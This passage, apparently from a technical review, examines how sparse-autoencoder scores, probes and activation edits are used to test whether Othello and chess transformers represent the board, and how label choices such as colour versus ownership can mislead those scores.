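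Karvonen and colleagues explain the gap between reconstruction and coverage as the toy example does. Many of their latents precisely detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. They also infer from the linear probes' higher reconstruction scores that the dictionaries don't capture all the information in the network. That is plausible, but some of the difference in scores may come from the rule for rebuilding the board. A linear probe can use all 512 numbers in the activation vector, while the rule uses only whether certain latents are on or off. They caution that a different rule could give qualitatively different results.

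Karvonen later applied the same scores to the neurons in the sixth layer, without a dictionary. Dictionaries scored higher, but he was surprised by how well the neurons did, especially in Othello-GPT. Singh and colleagues later found that many neurons in that layer follow simple rules about the board, which fits this result. Other researchers have since used both scores to compare kinds of dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports fairly similar peak scores for all the designs it tested.

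### Why Othello coverage cannot reach 1

The coverage of 0.52 for Othello looks worse than it probably is. Cao and colleagues describe the suite as having three classes for each square, "mine", "blank" and "theirs", which makes 192 labels. The suite doesn't actually score the blank ones, but it still divides by 192. Even a perfect dictionary could therefore score only

128 / 192 = 0.667

Cao and colleagues left this uncorrected so that their figures would remain comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues. This implies that the original 0.52 has the same ceiling. If so, the average best F1 score over the 128 labels that count is

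0.52 × 192 / 128 = 0.78

By the formula from the toy example, an F1 score of 0.52 would correspond to about three latents sharing each label equally, and 0.78 to about one and a half. The gap between coverage and reconstruction remains but is much smaller.

The baseline fits this reading too. A latent that is always on carries no information. A typical square holds one of the mover's discs about a quarter of the time, and one of the opponent's about as often, so for either label this latent has a precision of about 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. Multiplying this by 128/192 gives 0.27, the same as the coverage for the random network. The random network's dictionary need not contain such a latent, but it scores no better than the latent would alone. The useful range for Othello coverage therefore seems to be about 0.27 to 0.67, rather than 0 to 1.

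The linear probe's coverage of 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must have been calculated with a different denominator from the dictionary's 0.52. It shows that the labels are linearly decodable, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the dictionary misses.

Chess coverage may also have a maximum below 1. Of the 768 labels, 32 can never be true because no pawn can stand on the first or last rank, and the researchers don't score another 32 labels for pieces on their starting squares. If all 64 count as zeros in the average, the highest possible coverage is 704/768, or about 0.92.

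### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Karvonen and colleagues warn that preconceptions can affect both scores. The list of labels may leave out strategic concepts or other features that the network uses. The scores also apply only to chess and Othello, and the researchers consider it a major challenge to find similar measures for ordinary language. The scores don't show whether the latents would be useful for other interpretability work.

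In his post, Karvonen adds that nobody knows what the highest coverage should be. Even without the ceiling from the denominator, a dictionary that faithfully reconstructs the network's representations might score well below 1, because its latents could match the network's features perfectly while those features don't match the labels one to one.

He still assumes that both networks track the board, because the linear probes are accurate, the interventions succeed, and the networks could not have memorised so many games. These are good reasons to expect a high reconstruction score, but not a coverage of 1. He is less sure that the chess network represents high-level concepts such as forks.

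## How can the choice of labels mislead the score?

Coverage and board reconstruction compare a dictionary's latents with labels that researchers wrote. A perfect latent can score badly if the researchers described the board in different terms. When labels are easy to guess, a latent can also score well with almost no information about the board. Both problems happen with real dictionaries, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single Othello square.

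### A perfect latent with a score of 0.50

Suppose a square holds one of the mover's discs in 40% of positions, one of the opponent's in 40%, and nothing in 20%. Black and White are each to move in half the positions, and the percentages are the same on both players' turns. The dictionary has a latent that is on exactly when the square is "mine", but the researchers score it against the label "black".

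The disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn (20% of positions) or "theirs" on White's turn (another 20%). The latent is on in 40% of positions, and the disc is black in only half of those, so its precision is 0.5. It also misses half of the positions with a black disc, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.50. Here is how it compares with some other latents:

| The latent is on when | Precision for "black" | Recall for "black" | F1 for "black" | F1 for "mine" |
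|---|---|---|---|---|
| the square is "mine" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| the square is not empty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| always | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| the square is "mine" and Black is to move | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The perfect ownership latent gets the lowest score for "black", below even a latent that is always on and carries no information about the board. Coverage counts only the highest-scoring latent for each label, so the dictionary's score for "black" would come from the crude "not empty" latent, and the perfect one would not count. Board reconstruction requires a precision of 0.95, which none of the first three latents reaches, so a dictionary with only those three would never predict a black disc and its reconstruction score would be zero.

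The latent in the last row is half of a feature, since it detects "mine" only on Black's turns. Suppose another dictionary splits "mine" and "theirs" by whose turn it is, so it has four latents for the square. Two of them, "mine with Black to move" and "theirs with White to move", together detect every black disc without error. This dictionary has a coverage of 0.67 and a reconstruction score of 1, whether the labels are colours or owners. A dictionary with one clean latent for "mine" and one for "theirs" scores 1 on both measures with ownership labels, but with colour labels its coverage is 0.50 and its reconstruction score is 0. The fragmented dictionary therefore scores higher than the clean one when the labels are colours.

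The example also shows that a high reconstruction score doesn't mean the network has a direction for the label. The rule predicts "black" if one latent *or* another is on, and each latent has its own cut-off. Together, the cut-offs and the "or" can compute colour from ownership and the side to move, as the hidden layer of a non-linear probe can.

If the researchers score only White's turns, the two clean latents match the colour labels perfectly. The dictionary's scores for colour rise to 1, although the dictionary has not changed.

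### A knight seen from both sides

Karvonen and colleagues score only White's turns, so their Othello results avoid this problem. But labeling pieces by owner is not always enough of a correction. One of their chess latents is for a knight on e2 or e7, and they interpret it as representing an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank.

In Othello, swapping the colours and the side to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. In chess, the pawns of the two sides move in opposite directions, so we also have to flip the board from top to bottom. Each legal move then becomes its mirror image, and a knight on e7 becomes a knight on e2. A network that treats both players alike would therefore benefit from describing squares by their distance from each player's side. It would still need ordinary coordinates to write its moves.

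Suppose that the interpretation is right, that the two cases are equally common, and that a knight rarely stands on the opponent's side of the e-file. The latent's score would then depend on the label as follows:

| Label | Turns scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black knight on e7 | both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Opponent's knight on e7 | both | 0.5 | about 1 | 0.67 |
| Opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from their back rank | both | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
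| Black knight on e7 | White's | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Labelling by ownership instead of colour fixes only part of the mismatch, because each label still refers to a fixed square. Someone who used ownership labels to score both players' turns might conclude that the latent responds to two unrelated squares, when it detects a single concept.

The evidence for that concept is thin. Karvonen and colleagues chose a description for this latent by looking at positions where it is highly active, a judgement they call subjective, and they show only one game for each square. A stricter test would count how often the latent responds to the mover's own knight on e2 or e7, which should almost never happen if the interpretation is right.

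### From 9 matches to a score of 0.95

Karvonen's post mentions an earlier search for latents that detect single squares. Linear probes could detect 180 of the 192 square states well, all except the 12 for the four centre squares. But the first dictionary had good latents for only 9. That number rose to 33 with the use of earlier layers and separate weights for the autoencoder's input and output. Karvonen and colleagues then reported a reconstruction score of 0.95.

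It would be easy to conclude that dictionaries had improved enormously. But the two projects differ in nearly every other respect too:

| | Earlier search | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | newly trained, about 5% illegal predictions | Li and colleagues' network, 0.01% illegal |
| Layer | 6, later also earlier layers | 6 |
| Dictionary | 1,024 latents | 4,096 or 8,192 latents |
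| Dictionary's training data | 100,000 games, used four times | 300 million tokens |
| Labels | mine, theirs and empty | mine and theirs |
| Turns scored | both players' | White's |
| Criterion | one latent with an AUROC above 0.9 | all latents with a precision of at least 0.95, combined |
| Result | 9 of 180 states, later 33 | F1 score of 0.95 |

The criteria alone could produce a large gap. In the AUROC, a tie between a true case and a false one counts as half a win. Suppose that a latent never responds when the label is false, and responds in a fraction *R* of the positions where it is true. It wins the comparison with probability *R* and ties otherwise, so

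AUROC = *R* + ½ (1 − *R*) = ½ (1 + *R*)

Such a latent has perfect precision, but it needs a recall above 0.8 to get an AUROC above 0.9. If it detects a piece only as part of a particular configuration and has a recall of 0.5, its AUROC is 0.75. It then fails the search's test, even though its precision makes it as useful as any latent for reconstruction.

The AUROC can also overstate how well a latent matches a label. Suppose a label is true in 10% of positions, and a latent is on in all of them and in a tenth of the others. Its AUROC is 0.95, so the latent passes, but its precision is only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09) = 0.53, far too low for reconstruction.

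All nine original matches were for "empty", but Karvonen and colleagues do not score empty squares. With their labels, the first dictionary would have had no matches under the old criterion. The original search also covered both players' turns, so a latent that detects "mine" only on White's turns would have a recall of about 0.5 there and 1 in the later project.

The inaccurate network probably isn't the main reason for the low count, because another group trained dictionaries on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' network and reported very similar results. The quality of the dictionary does seem to matter. The later coverage of 0.52, or about 0.78 with the unscored labels left out of the denominator, requires single latents with both good precision and good recall, so the newer dictionaries probably contain many more latents for individual squares. Scoring the old dictionary with the new criterion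 and the new dictionaries with the old one would show how much of the gap comes from the change in criterion.

Cao and colleagues come closer to isolating the dictionary's contribution. They used one network, one layer and one set of labels to compare eight kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 8,192 latents. Because sparsity affects the scores, they chose a version of each with about 184 to 260 latents active at a time. Reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The labels can't explain that range, because they were the same for every dictionary. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the dictionaries on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones.

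### High scores without a board

The choice of labels can also inflate a dictionary's score. Counting pieces on their starting squares raised the reconstruction score of the first-layer chess dictionary from 0.01 to 0.52. A latent that only indicates how early it is in the game can produce this effect. The rook on a1 has hardly ever moved in the first few moves, so such a latent predicts "white rook on a1" with a precision above 0.95, as it does for many other pieces. The rule then puts all of these pieces on the board whenever the latent is on.

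A linear probe on the sixth layer hardly benefits from easy labels. Such labels therefore help a poor method far more than a good one, which makes the difference between the methods look smaller than it is.

Karvonen and colleagues also scored dictionaries on individual chess concepts, for both the trained network and a copy with random weights. The table shows some of these scores. ("En passant" is a special pawn capture that is possible only immediately after the opponent moves a pawn two squares.)

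| Concept, for the player to move | Linear probe, trained | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
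| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A dictionary for the random network detects castling rights with a reconstruction score of 0.75, although that network has learned nothing about chess. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such scores can be high when a concept depends on the move number or on patterns in the text. Players usually have the right to castle early in the game and lose it later, and castling has its own notation. For "has a queen", the trained network's score of 0.97 is only slightly above the random network's 0.95. But for en passant, the random network scores zero, so the trained network's 0.92 must come from something it learned.

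A latent that is always on can also produce high coverage. If a label is true in a fraction *p* of positions, the F1 score of such a latent is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which equals 0.52 when *p* is 0.35. If players can give check in about 35% of positions, which seems plausible, an always-on latent could match the random network's coverage for "can give check" without carrying any information. The trained network scores 0.54. Karvonen and colleagues take this score to mean that at least one latent classifies the concept moderately well, but that latent may do little better than one that is always on.

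Comparison with a random network doesn't expose every shortcut, however. The label "is in check" has perfect scores in the trained network and a reconstruction score of zero in the random one, but this gap doesn't show that the trained network works out attacks on the king. The transcripts mark every check with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", so when it is White's turn, White is in check exactly when Black's last move ended with this sign. The trained network could have learned to detect the sign, while a network with random weights has had no training to single it out. To see whether the network computes checks from the board, researchers would have to remove the plus signs from the transcripts and train a new network.

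### Starting from the latents

Coverage checks whether each label has a matching latent, while Zhang looks for a rule, built from a long list of labels, that predicts when each latent is on. A latent that matches no label or rule therefore doesn't affect coverage, but it lowers the share of latents that Zhang can explain.

Zhang trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the six layers of the 6×6 Othello network. Each autoencoder has 8,192 latents, though in most layers fewer than 1,000 are ever active. Each latent stays off below a learned threshold. During training, Zhang inserted the autoencoder into the network and rewarded it for keeping the predictions accurate while using few latents, without requiring it to copy the activations accurately. With any one of the autoencoders in place, between 99.3% and 99.6% of the network's top predictions were legal, compared with 99.62% for the original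 network.

The list contains about 700 yes-or-no labels. It describes every square both by colour (black or white) and by owner (mine or theirs), so Zhang didn't have to choose between the two in advance. Other labels record the last six moves, which discs the latest move flipped and in which directions, and which squares players have used so far. There are also labels for the number of discs, the stage of the game, how full the corners and edges are, and how many legal moves there are and where they tend to be.

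For each latent, Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where it was on and off, and trained decision trees to tell them apart. The trees were up to ten tests deep. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 score of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the best one if none reached that score.

| Layer | Latents analysed | F1 above 0.99 | Share above 0.99 | Share above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
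| First | 617 | 221 | 35.8% | 50% |
| Second | 714 | 201 | 28.2% | 61% |
| Third | 663 | 137 | 20.7% | 64% |
| Fourth | 351 | 54 | 15.4% | 64% |
| Fifth | 460 | 47 | 10.2% | 59% |
| Sixth | 4,108 | 280 | 6.8% | 43% |

The share of latents with an almost perfect rule falls with each successive layer. Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts, while later ones have complex, distributed representations. Du and colleagues describe a similar progression in the 8×8 network, from fixed attributes such as the edges of the board to changes in who holds each square.

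The trend looks different if we count latents instead of taking percentages. The sixth layer has the smallest share of almost perfectly explained latents but the largest number, 280, because its dictionary uses far more latents than the others. A score like coverage, which ignores latents without a match, could therefore be as high for the sixth layer as for the first. The board also becomes easier to decode over the first five layers, with the accuracy of Zhang's linear ownership probes rising from 79.0% to 98.0%, even though the share of latents with a simple rule drops by more than two-thirds.

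Many of the easiest latents to explain detect that a certain square is still empty. One first-layer latent is on until someone plays on square 8 and off from then on, and a decision tree with a single question predicts it perfectly. Zhang found similar latents for square 16 in the third layer and square 27 in the fourth, and a second-layer latent that requires two squares to be empty. The scores that Karvonen and colleagues use don't count empty squares, so the dictionary would get no credit for these latents, although they are among the clearest that anyone has found in an Othello network.

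Zhang's F1 scores are not comparable with those behind coverage, because Zhang used equal numbers of positions with the latent on and off. Suppose that a tree correctly classifies 99% of each kind, which gives it an F1 score of 0.99 on balanced data. If the latent is on in only 1% of real positions, the tree's precision over a whole set of games is

0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

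and its F1 score is 0.66. For a latent that is on 5% of the time, which is about average for the sixth layer, the F1 score would be 0.91. Zhang's method is still a sensible way to find out what a latent responds to, but "F1 above 0.99" is a weaker claim here than it would be for ordinary games.

A good score also doesn't guarantee a simple description, because ten questions in a row can produce a very complicated rule. Zhang notes that most of the better-explained latents in the last layer of a related kind of dictionary, the transcoder, need deep trees that people can't really understand. (A transcoder imitates what a layer's feed-forward network computes instead of rewriting the residual stream.)

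### Are the labels inadequate, or the dictionary?

Some latents had no tree that predicted them well. The trees may have been too weak to combine the labels properly, or the list may have lacked the right labels. To separate these explanations, Zhang trained random forests, each of which combines the votes of 100 trees, on the same labels.

If a forest succeeds where a single tree fails, the labels contain the information but the rule is complicated. This was true of 7.7% of the autoencoder latents and 13.3% of the transcoder latents. If neither gets an F1 score above 0.9, Zhang classifies the latent as "Feature Insufficient", meaning that the labels don't capture what it detects. This was true of 20.0% of the autoencoder latents and 13.1% of the transcoder latents. Zhang concludes that the list of labels is the main obstacle and that researchers should look for better labels.

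The percentages are uncertain. In this analysis, both a single tree and a forest explain 70.3% of the autoencoder latents with an F1 score above 0.9. But in the results by layer, single trees pass that threshold for only 3,441 of 6,913 latents, or 50%. The two analyses may have used different samples or splits. The totals also depend heavily on the sixth layer, which contains about 59% of the latents.

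A forest's failure doesn't show that information is missing from the labels either. The list describes every square on the board, so it contains all the information needed to compute any property of the current position, but it may not provide a *short* description of that property. For example, Zhang's list includes a summary of the legal moves but no label for each square where the player may move. On a 6×6 board, 12 patterns make a move in a given corner legal, four along each of three lines. With the right label, a latent for that move would have a one-word description, but trees that can use only individual squares would need many questions. Adding the label could turn a "Feature Insufficient" latent into one of the simplest in the dictionary.

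The dictionary itself could also be the problem. A latent might mix two unrelated variables, or contain a fragment of one that training split arbitrarily. Even a perfect list would have no natural label for it. Zhang argues that because the network's predictions are almost as accurate with the dictionaries in place, the unexplained latents must reflect the network's own representations and not a failure of training. That conclusion is too strong, since different dictionaries can preserve the same predictions. Even exact reconstruction allows more than one choice of latents, as the earlier example with the knight and the pawn showed. Zhang's training is even less restrictive, because it rewards accurate predictions and not accurate copies of the activations.

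The 13% to 20% figure therefore measures how poorly the latents, the labels and the trees fit together, and can't be attributed to the labels alone. Adding labels, such as one for each legal move, and counting how many latents become easy to explain would help separate the causes. So would training several dictionaries from different random starting points. Unexplained latents that keep appearing probably reflect something in the network that the labels miss, while those that appear only once are more likely to be accidents of training.

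### Four reasons for a missing label

When no latent matches a label, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Reason | What a linear probe finds | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary failed | The label is easy to decode | Run the probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. If it now fails, the dictionary lost the information. Also try other dictionaries with the same labels. |
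| The network lacks the variable | The probe does no better than on a random network | Train a non-linear probe, which should fail too. |
| The network uses a different frame, such as ownership instead of colour | The probe is weak over all turns but accurate on one player's turns | Relabel the positions from the mover's point of view and score the same latents again. |
| The dictionary divides the board at a different grain, such as configurations instead of squares | The label is easy to decode | Look for latents with high precision and low recall, and test whether several of them together recover the label. |

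More than one of these can apply to the same label. A dictionary can also keep all the information about a label but spread it over so many latents that no small group of them recovers the label. The probe would then still work on the reconstructed activations.

The low chess scores show why it helps to start with the probe. For "can give check", the linear probe scores 0.93 and reconstruction only 0.27. The network clearly has the information, and colour can't be the problem because Karvonen and colleagues score only White's turns. The remaining explanations are that the dictionary lost the information or that its latents divide it up differently from the label. A player can give check in many ways, and a probe can add up weak evidence for all of them, while the reconstruction rule needs individual latents that are right at least 95% of the time. Running the probe on the reconstructed activations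 would show whether the dictionary kept this evidence.

For forks and pins, even the linear probes score only 0.68 and 0.67, so the dictionary can't account for the whole shortfall. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent these concepts linearly, and say more experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all. On the random network, the probes score only 0.01 and 0.00, so the trained network must have at least some relevant information. A non-linear probe could show whether it has the rest in another form.

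These probe scores may also be too low, because a classifier trained on a rare label tends to predict "no" unless its confidence is high. On the random network, the probe scores 0.00 for pins while the best latent scores 0.25. A latent that was always on would also score 0.25 if one position in seven had a pin. The researchers try ten cut-offs for each latent and keep the best result, so a fair comparison would choose the probe's cut-off the same way.

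The breadth of a label probably matters for pins too. "Has a pinned piece" is a single label that covers every piece and direction on the board. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate a latent that activates on moves that block a diagonal check and leave the blocking piece pinned, wherever this happens on the board. This is a recognisable chess concept, but the latent would have low recall for the general label because it would miss all the pins that arise in other ways. Separate labels for different kinds of pin would show whether the dictionary has latents for the others.

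## How can one test which variable the network uses?

A dictionary can match a set of labels badly for several reasons, and even a good match doesn't show that the network uses the labelled variables. Researchers have to test the network itself. Comparing probes is the easiest way to narrow down the candidate variables, and testing positions where the candidates differ narrows them down further. But only an intervention, which changes the activations in the middle of a run, can show that the output depends on a variable.

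### Training the same probe on both labels

A fair comparison uses the same kind of probe for each label. Li and colleagues decoded colour with a non-linear probe, and Nanda and colleagues decoded ownership with a linear one, so the difference between their scores reflects both the probe and the label. Garg tried all four combinations of probe and label on the original network, with about 4,700 positions per square. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the accuracy for colour from 0.745 to 0.892 but made no difference for ownership, which again suggests that the network stores ownership as a direction.

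A flexible probe may learn labels that have little to do with the network. One safeguard is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of language models. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to learn. Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the network uses the label, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out.

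Colour and ownership are largely controls for each other. Both labels have three classes and come from the same games, and a linear probe has the same number of weights for either. The probe's capacity therefore can't explain why the probe succeeds on ownership and fails on colour.

Testing a single label requires an outside control, such as a network with random weights. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks on normal Othello and three simplified versions. In one version, players place discs by the normal rule but never flip any. Every game then fills in the same chequerboard in a different order, so the colour of each square is fixed in advance. Probes read the board perfectly from both the trained network and a network with random weights, so the perfect score is no evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

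A network with random weights can be too weak a control if the label correlates with something that any trained network would learn. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin generated games in which a biased player chose the legal move closest to a preferred corner of the board 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Probes on a network trained on these games identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes on a network trained on unbiased games reached 93%, because discs pile up in the preferred corner and the network represents the discs. At most the remaining six percentage points could come from a separate variable for the bias.

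### Positions on which the labels disagree

Two variables that always agree in the test positions will get the same score, whatever the network uses. Researchers therefore need positions that separate them:

| Rival variables | Positions that separate them |
|---|---|
| "Black" and "mine" | A black disc on the same square, once with Black to move and once with White |
| Odd or even move number, and the side to move | Positions after one forced pass |
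| The whole board and the legal-move set | Different boards with the same legal moves |

Forced passes are the least explored of these. After one unrecorded pass, counting moves gives the wrong player to move, so labels based on the count swap "mine" and "theirs" for every disc compared with labels based on the actual player to move.

One can test this without new training by applying an ownership probe trained on games without passes to positions after a single pass. The probe should identify the owner of nearly every disc correctly if the network tracks the actual side to move, and incorrectly if the network only counts moves.

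Baldwin, like Cao and colleagues, labels discs by whose turn it actually is. Nanda and colleagues go by whether the step is odd or even, which can give wrong labels after a pass, and they do not report results separately for those positions. Passes happen mostly near the end of the game, so wrong labels could account for part of the drop in their probes' accuracy there.

Baldwin's network may not face the same problem as the original network, because its vocabulary includes a token for passing. If the transcripts include this token at every pass, each turn is exactly one token, and counting tokens still shows whose turn it is. Baldwin gives forced passes as a reason the network might need an explicit variable for the side to move, but does not say whether the transcripts mark them.

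If changing a disc doesn't affect the current legal moves, the network's next prediction should stay the same whether or not the network uses that disc. Brodjian and colleagues skip such cases in their editing experiments. To test them, one would have to change the disc and check the predictions one or more moves later. But an edit at one point in the transcript may not last, because the network recomputes much of the board after each move. Brodjian and colleagues found that edits persist if they also rewrite the activations at earlier moves.

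### Changing who owns a disc

Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the ownership directions by changing the owner of one disc in each of 1,000 positions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, they added the probe's direction *d* for "mine" on that square to the residual stream at every layer:

*x*′ = *x* + *αd*

where *α* sets the size of the push. As in their experiments with erasing discs, they compared the network's top *N* predictions with the *N* legal moves on the edited board.

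| Edit | Average number of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Li and colleagues' gradient method | 0.12 |
| Adding an ownership direction | 0.10 |

Errors come in pairs, because each legal move missing from the top *N* is replaced by an illegal one. An average of 0.10 errors per position therefore means that at most one position in 20 had any error.

The result shows that the network's predictions depend on these directions, but a single successful edit can't show whether a direction means "mine" or "black". Suppose that Black is to move and D4 holds a white disc. Pushing D4 towards "mine" and pushing it towards "black" are the same edit, and both should produce the legal moves for a board with a black disc on D4. The two interpretations make different predictions only when we use the same vector on White's turn:

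| Position | If the vector means "mine" | If the vector means "black" |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move, D4 white | D4 becomes black | D4 becomes black |
| White to move, D4 black | D4 becomes white | No change |
| White to move, D4 white | No change | D4 becomes black |

The deciding evidence is that one vector works for both players. Nanda and colleagues don't report the results separately by side to move, but their average is low enough to settle the matter. If the vector meant "black", an edit meant to give White a black disc would only push that disc further towards black. The legal moves would stay as they were, leaving about 2.72 errors. For the overall average to be only 0.10, such failures could make up at most

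0.10 / 2.72 = 3.7%

of the cases. Unless nearly all of the 1,000 positions had the same player to move, the vector must mean "mine" on both players' turns.

Some sets of edits don't allow this inference. Brodjian and colleagues edit the board after exactly 20 moves in every test game, so Black is to move in all of them unless someone has passed. The success of their edits therefore could not by itself distinguish "mine" from "black", although their probes cover all stages of the game.

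In the gradient method, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear colour probe's output was the colour they wanted. They started at a chosen layer and repeated this at every later one. Their edits specified the disc's colour and not its owner, yet worked almost as well as those of Nanda and colleagues, so a low error count alone doesn't favour ownership over colour. However, an ownership edit adds a fixed vector, while the gradient method works out a new change for each position.

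### Changing whose turn it is

If ownership is the product of colour and the side to move, changing the side to move should affect the predictions only while the network is still computing who owns each disc. After that, reversing it without changing ownership shouldn't change the predicted legal moves, as in the toy network with *s* and *o*.

Baldwin trained probes to detect which player was to move, and they quickly reached over 99% accuracy. The probe directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exact opposites. Adding the opposite direction after the first layer made the network predict mostly the other player's legal moves. In one example, the moves it gave high probability were almost the right set, but included two illegal ones.

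The board probes showed that the edit did not change the decoded board immediately. Over the following layers, the network rebuilt the board from the other player's point of view but got some squares wrong, and the illegal moves were consistent with these errors. Edits after the third layer could still work but had to be stronger, and edits in the first few moves of a game mostly failed.

This is evidence that the network first uses the side to move to work out ownership, and then uses ownership to find the legal moves. Probes alone could not have shown this order, because both variables are easy to decode.

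### Edits with side effects

An edit should change only the chosen variable. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The board probes showed that the edit had also flipped B2. The directions for A1 and B2 overlap, as those for neighbouring squares tend to.

The overlap could come from the network or from the probe. A probe only has to predict A1 accurately, so it may use the disc on B2 as a weak clue. Adding the probe's direction for A1 then changes B2 as well. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers can change several squares at once by adding the vectors for each edit, but this also adds any overlaps, so the side effects accumulate. Baldwin considers it infeasible to change ten or more discs this way.

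Baldwin instead replaced the whole board. The probe turns 512 activations into 192 scores, three per square, and its pseudoinverse turns a desired set of scores back into an activation vector. Baldwin computed this vector for a position from a different game and overwrote the residual stream with it at a single layer, which removed everything at that point that the probe doesn't read. The network still separated legal moves on the new board from illegal ones clearly, though not perfectly. This suggests that the board is nearly all the network needs at that layer, whereas changing one disc shows that the network uses that disc.

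In about 28,000 such replacements, those at the fourth and fifth layers worked best. After replacements at earlier layers, the network mostly went back to the real board, because later attention layers still read the real transcript. Replacements at later layers removed parts of the move calculation that the network had already done. The board probe was most accurate at the sixth layer, which was not one of the best layers for changing the board.

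The bias towards a corner was much harder to edit. Baldwin could sometimes make the network's top move the one closest to a new corner, but the network still gave the old top move a higher probability than the other legal moves. Stronger edits made it give all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The edit also immediately disturbed the decoded board, which later layers gradually restored. Although the probe was 99% accurate, it had not isolated a variable that Baldwin could change without changing the board.

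### Boards that probes can read but not change

Brodjian and colleagues tested how often a readable board is also editable. They kept the architecture and training the same and changed only the game's rules. In two of their three simplified versions, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, with or without flips. In the third, players place discs by the normal rule but never flip them.

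They compared three kinds of edit. The linear edit makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the desired reading on a linear probe. The gradient edit follows the gradient of a non-linear probe, as Li and colleagues did. For the third, they trained a small network to map boards to activations and replaced the whole activation vector with its output. In the table, each edit's score runs from −1, where the predictions still match the original board, to +1, where they match the edited one. A probe score is the share of errors that a linear probe removes compared with always guessing a square's most common state.

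| Game | Probe on the move list | Probe on the network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Normal placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The boards that are easiest to read from the network are also the hardest to change. In the last game, a disc's square determines its colour, so the training games never show what would happen if a disc had the other colour. The network therefore doesn't need to store colour separately from whether the square is filled.

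The third game is less clear-cut because its legal moves do depend on who owns each disc. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the map on a single point in the game instead of all of them, its score rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The network can therefore respond to a changed disc, but no single map captures that response for the whole game, possibly because a disc's colour never changes after its move. The network can then read the colour from the transcript when needed, without storing a complete board.

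A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable. Whether an edit works also depends on the layer. In normal Othello, the linear edit and the learned map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards, where the network had begun to compute its move. Baldwin's replacements followed nearly the same pattern in a separately trained network.

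A successful edit can also mislead, because it may change something other than the intended variable. Brodjian and colleagues trained other networks to predict one-dimensional pictures of two moving discs. Linear edits failed to change the discs' positions (−0.10), but a learned map from positions to activations succeeded (+0.59). The researchers concluded that the map inserted the network's partly computed picture of the next frame, and that the network may never have stored the positions. In Othello, a map could similarly insert a list of legal moves instead of a board. That seems unlikely here, because the map failed in the late layers, where such a list should be easiest to insert.

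### Forcing illegal moves in chess

All of these edits start from ordinary games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead looked for legal chess games that make a network fail. They trained 24 networks on six collections of games, using four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

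An opponent then played White against each network from 1,000 openings. It always moved legally, choosing the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these games, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on 16 million human games did better from familiar openings, but after 60 random opening moves it made an illegal move in 86% of games against the same kind of opponent. All 24 networks made illegal moves in some games.

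Another opponent chose moves that made the board decoded by a linear probe as wrong as possible, to test whether the networks use that board. If they did, this attack should have been effective. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in only 54% of games, less often than random play. Only 14% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the probe's board, so in most failures that board correctly ruled out the network's move.

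Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the networks. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because their probes read only the last layer. In Othello, edits to the board fail in the late layers even though the network uses the board earlier. The board in the last layer of a chess network could also remain from an earlier stage, where it did affect the move. Changing the board in the middle layers would test this more directly.

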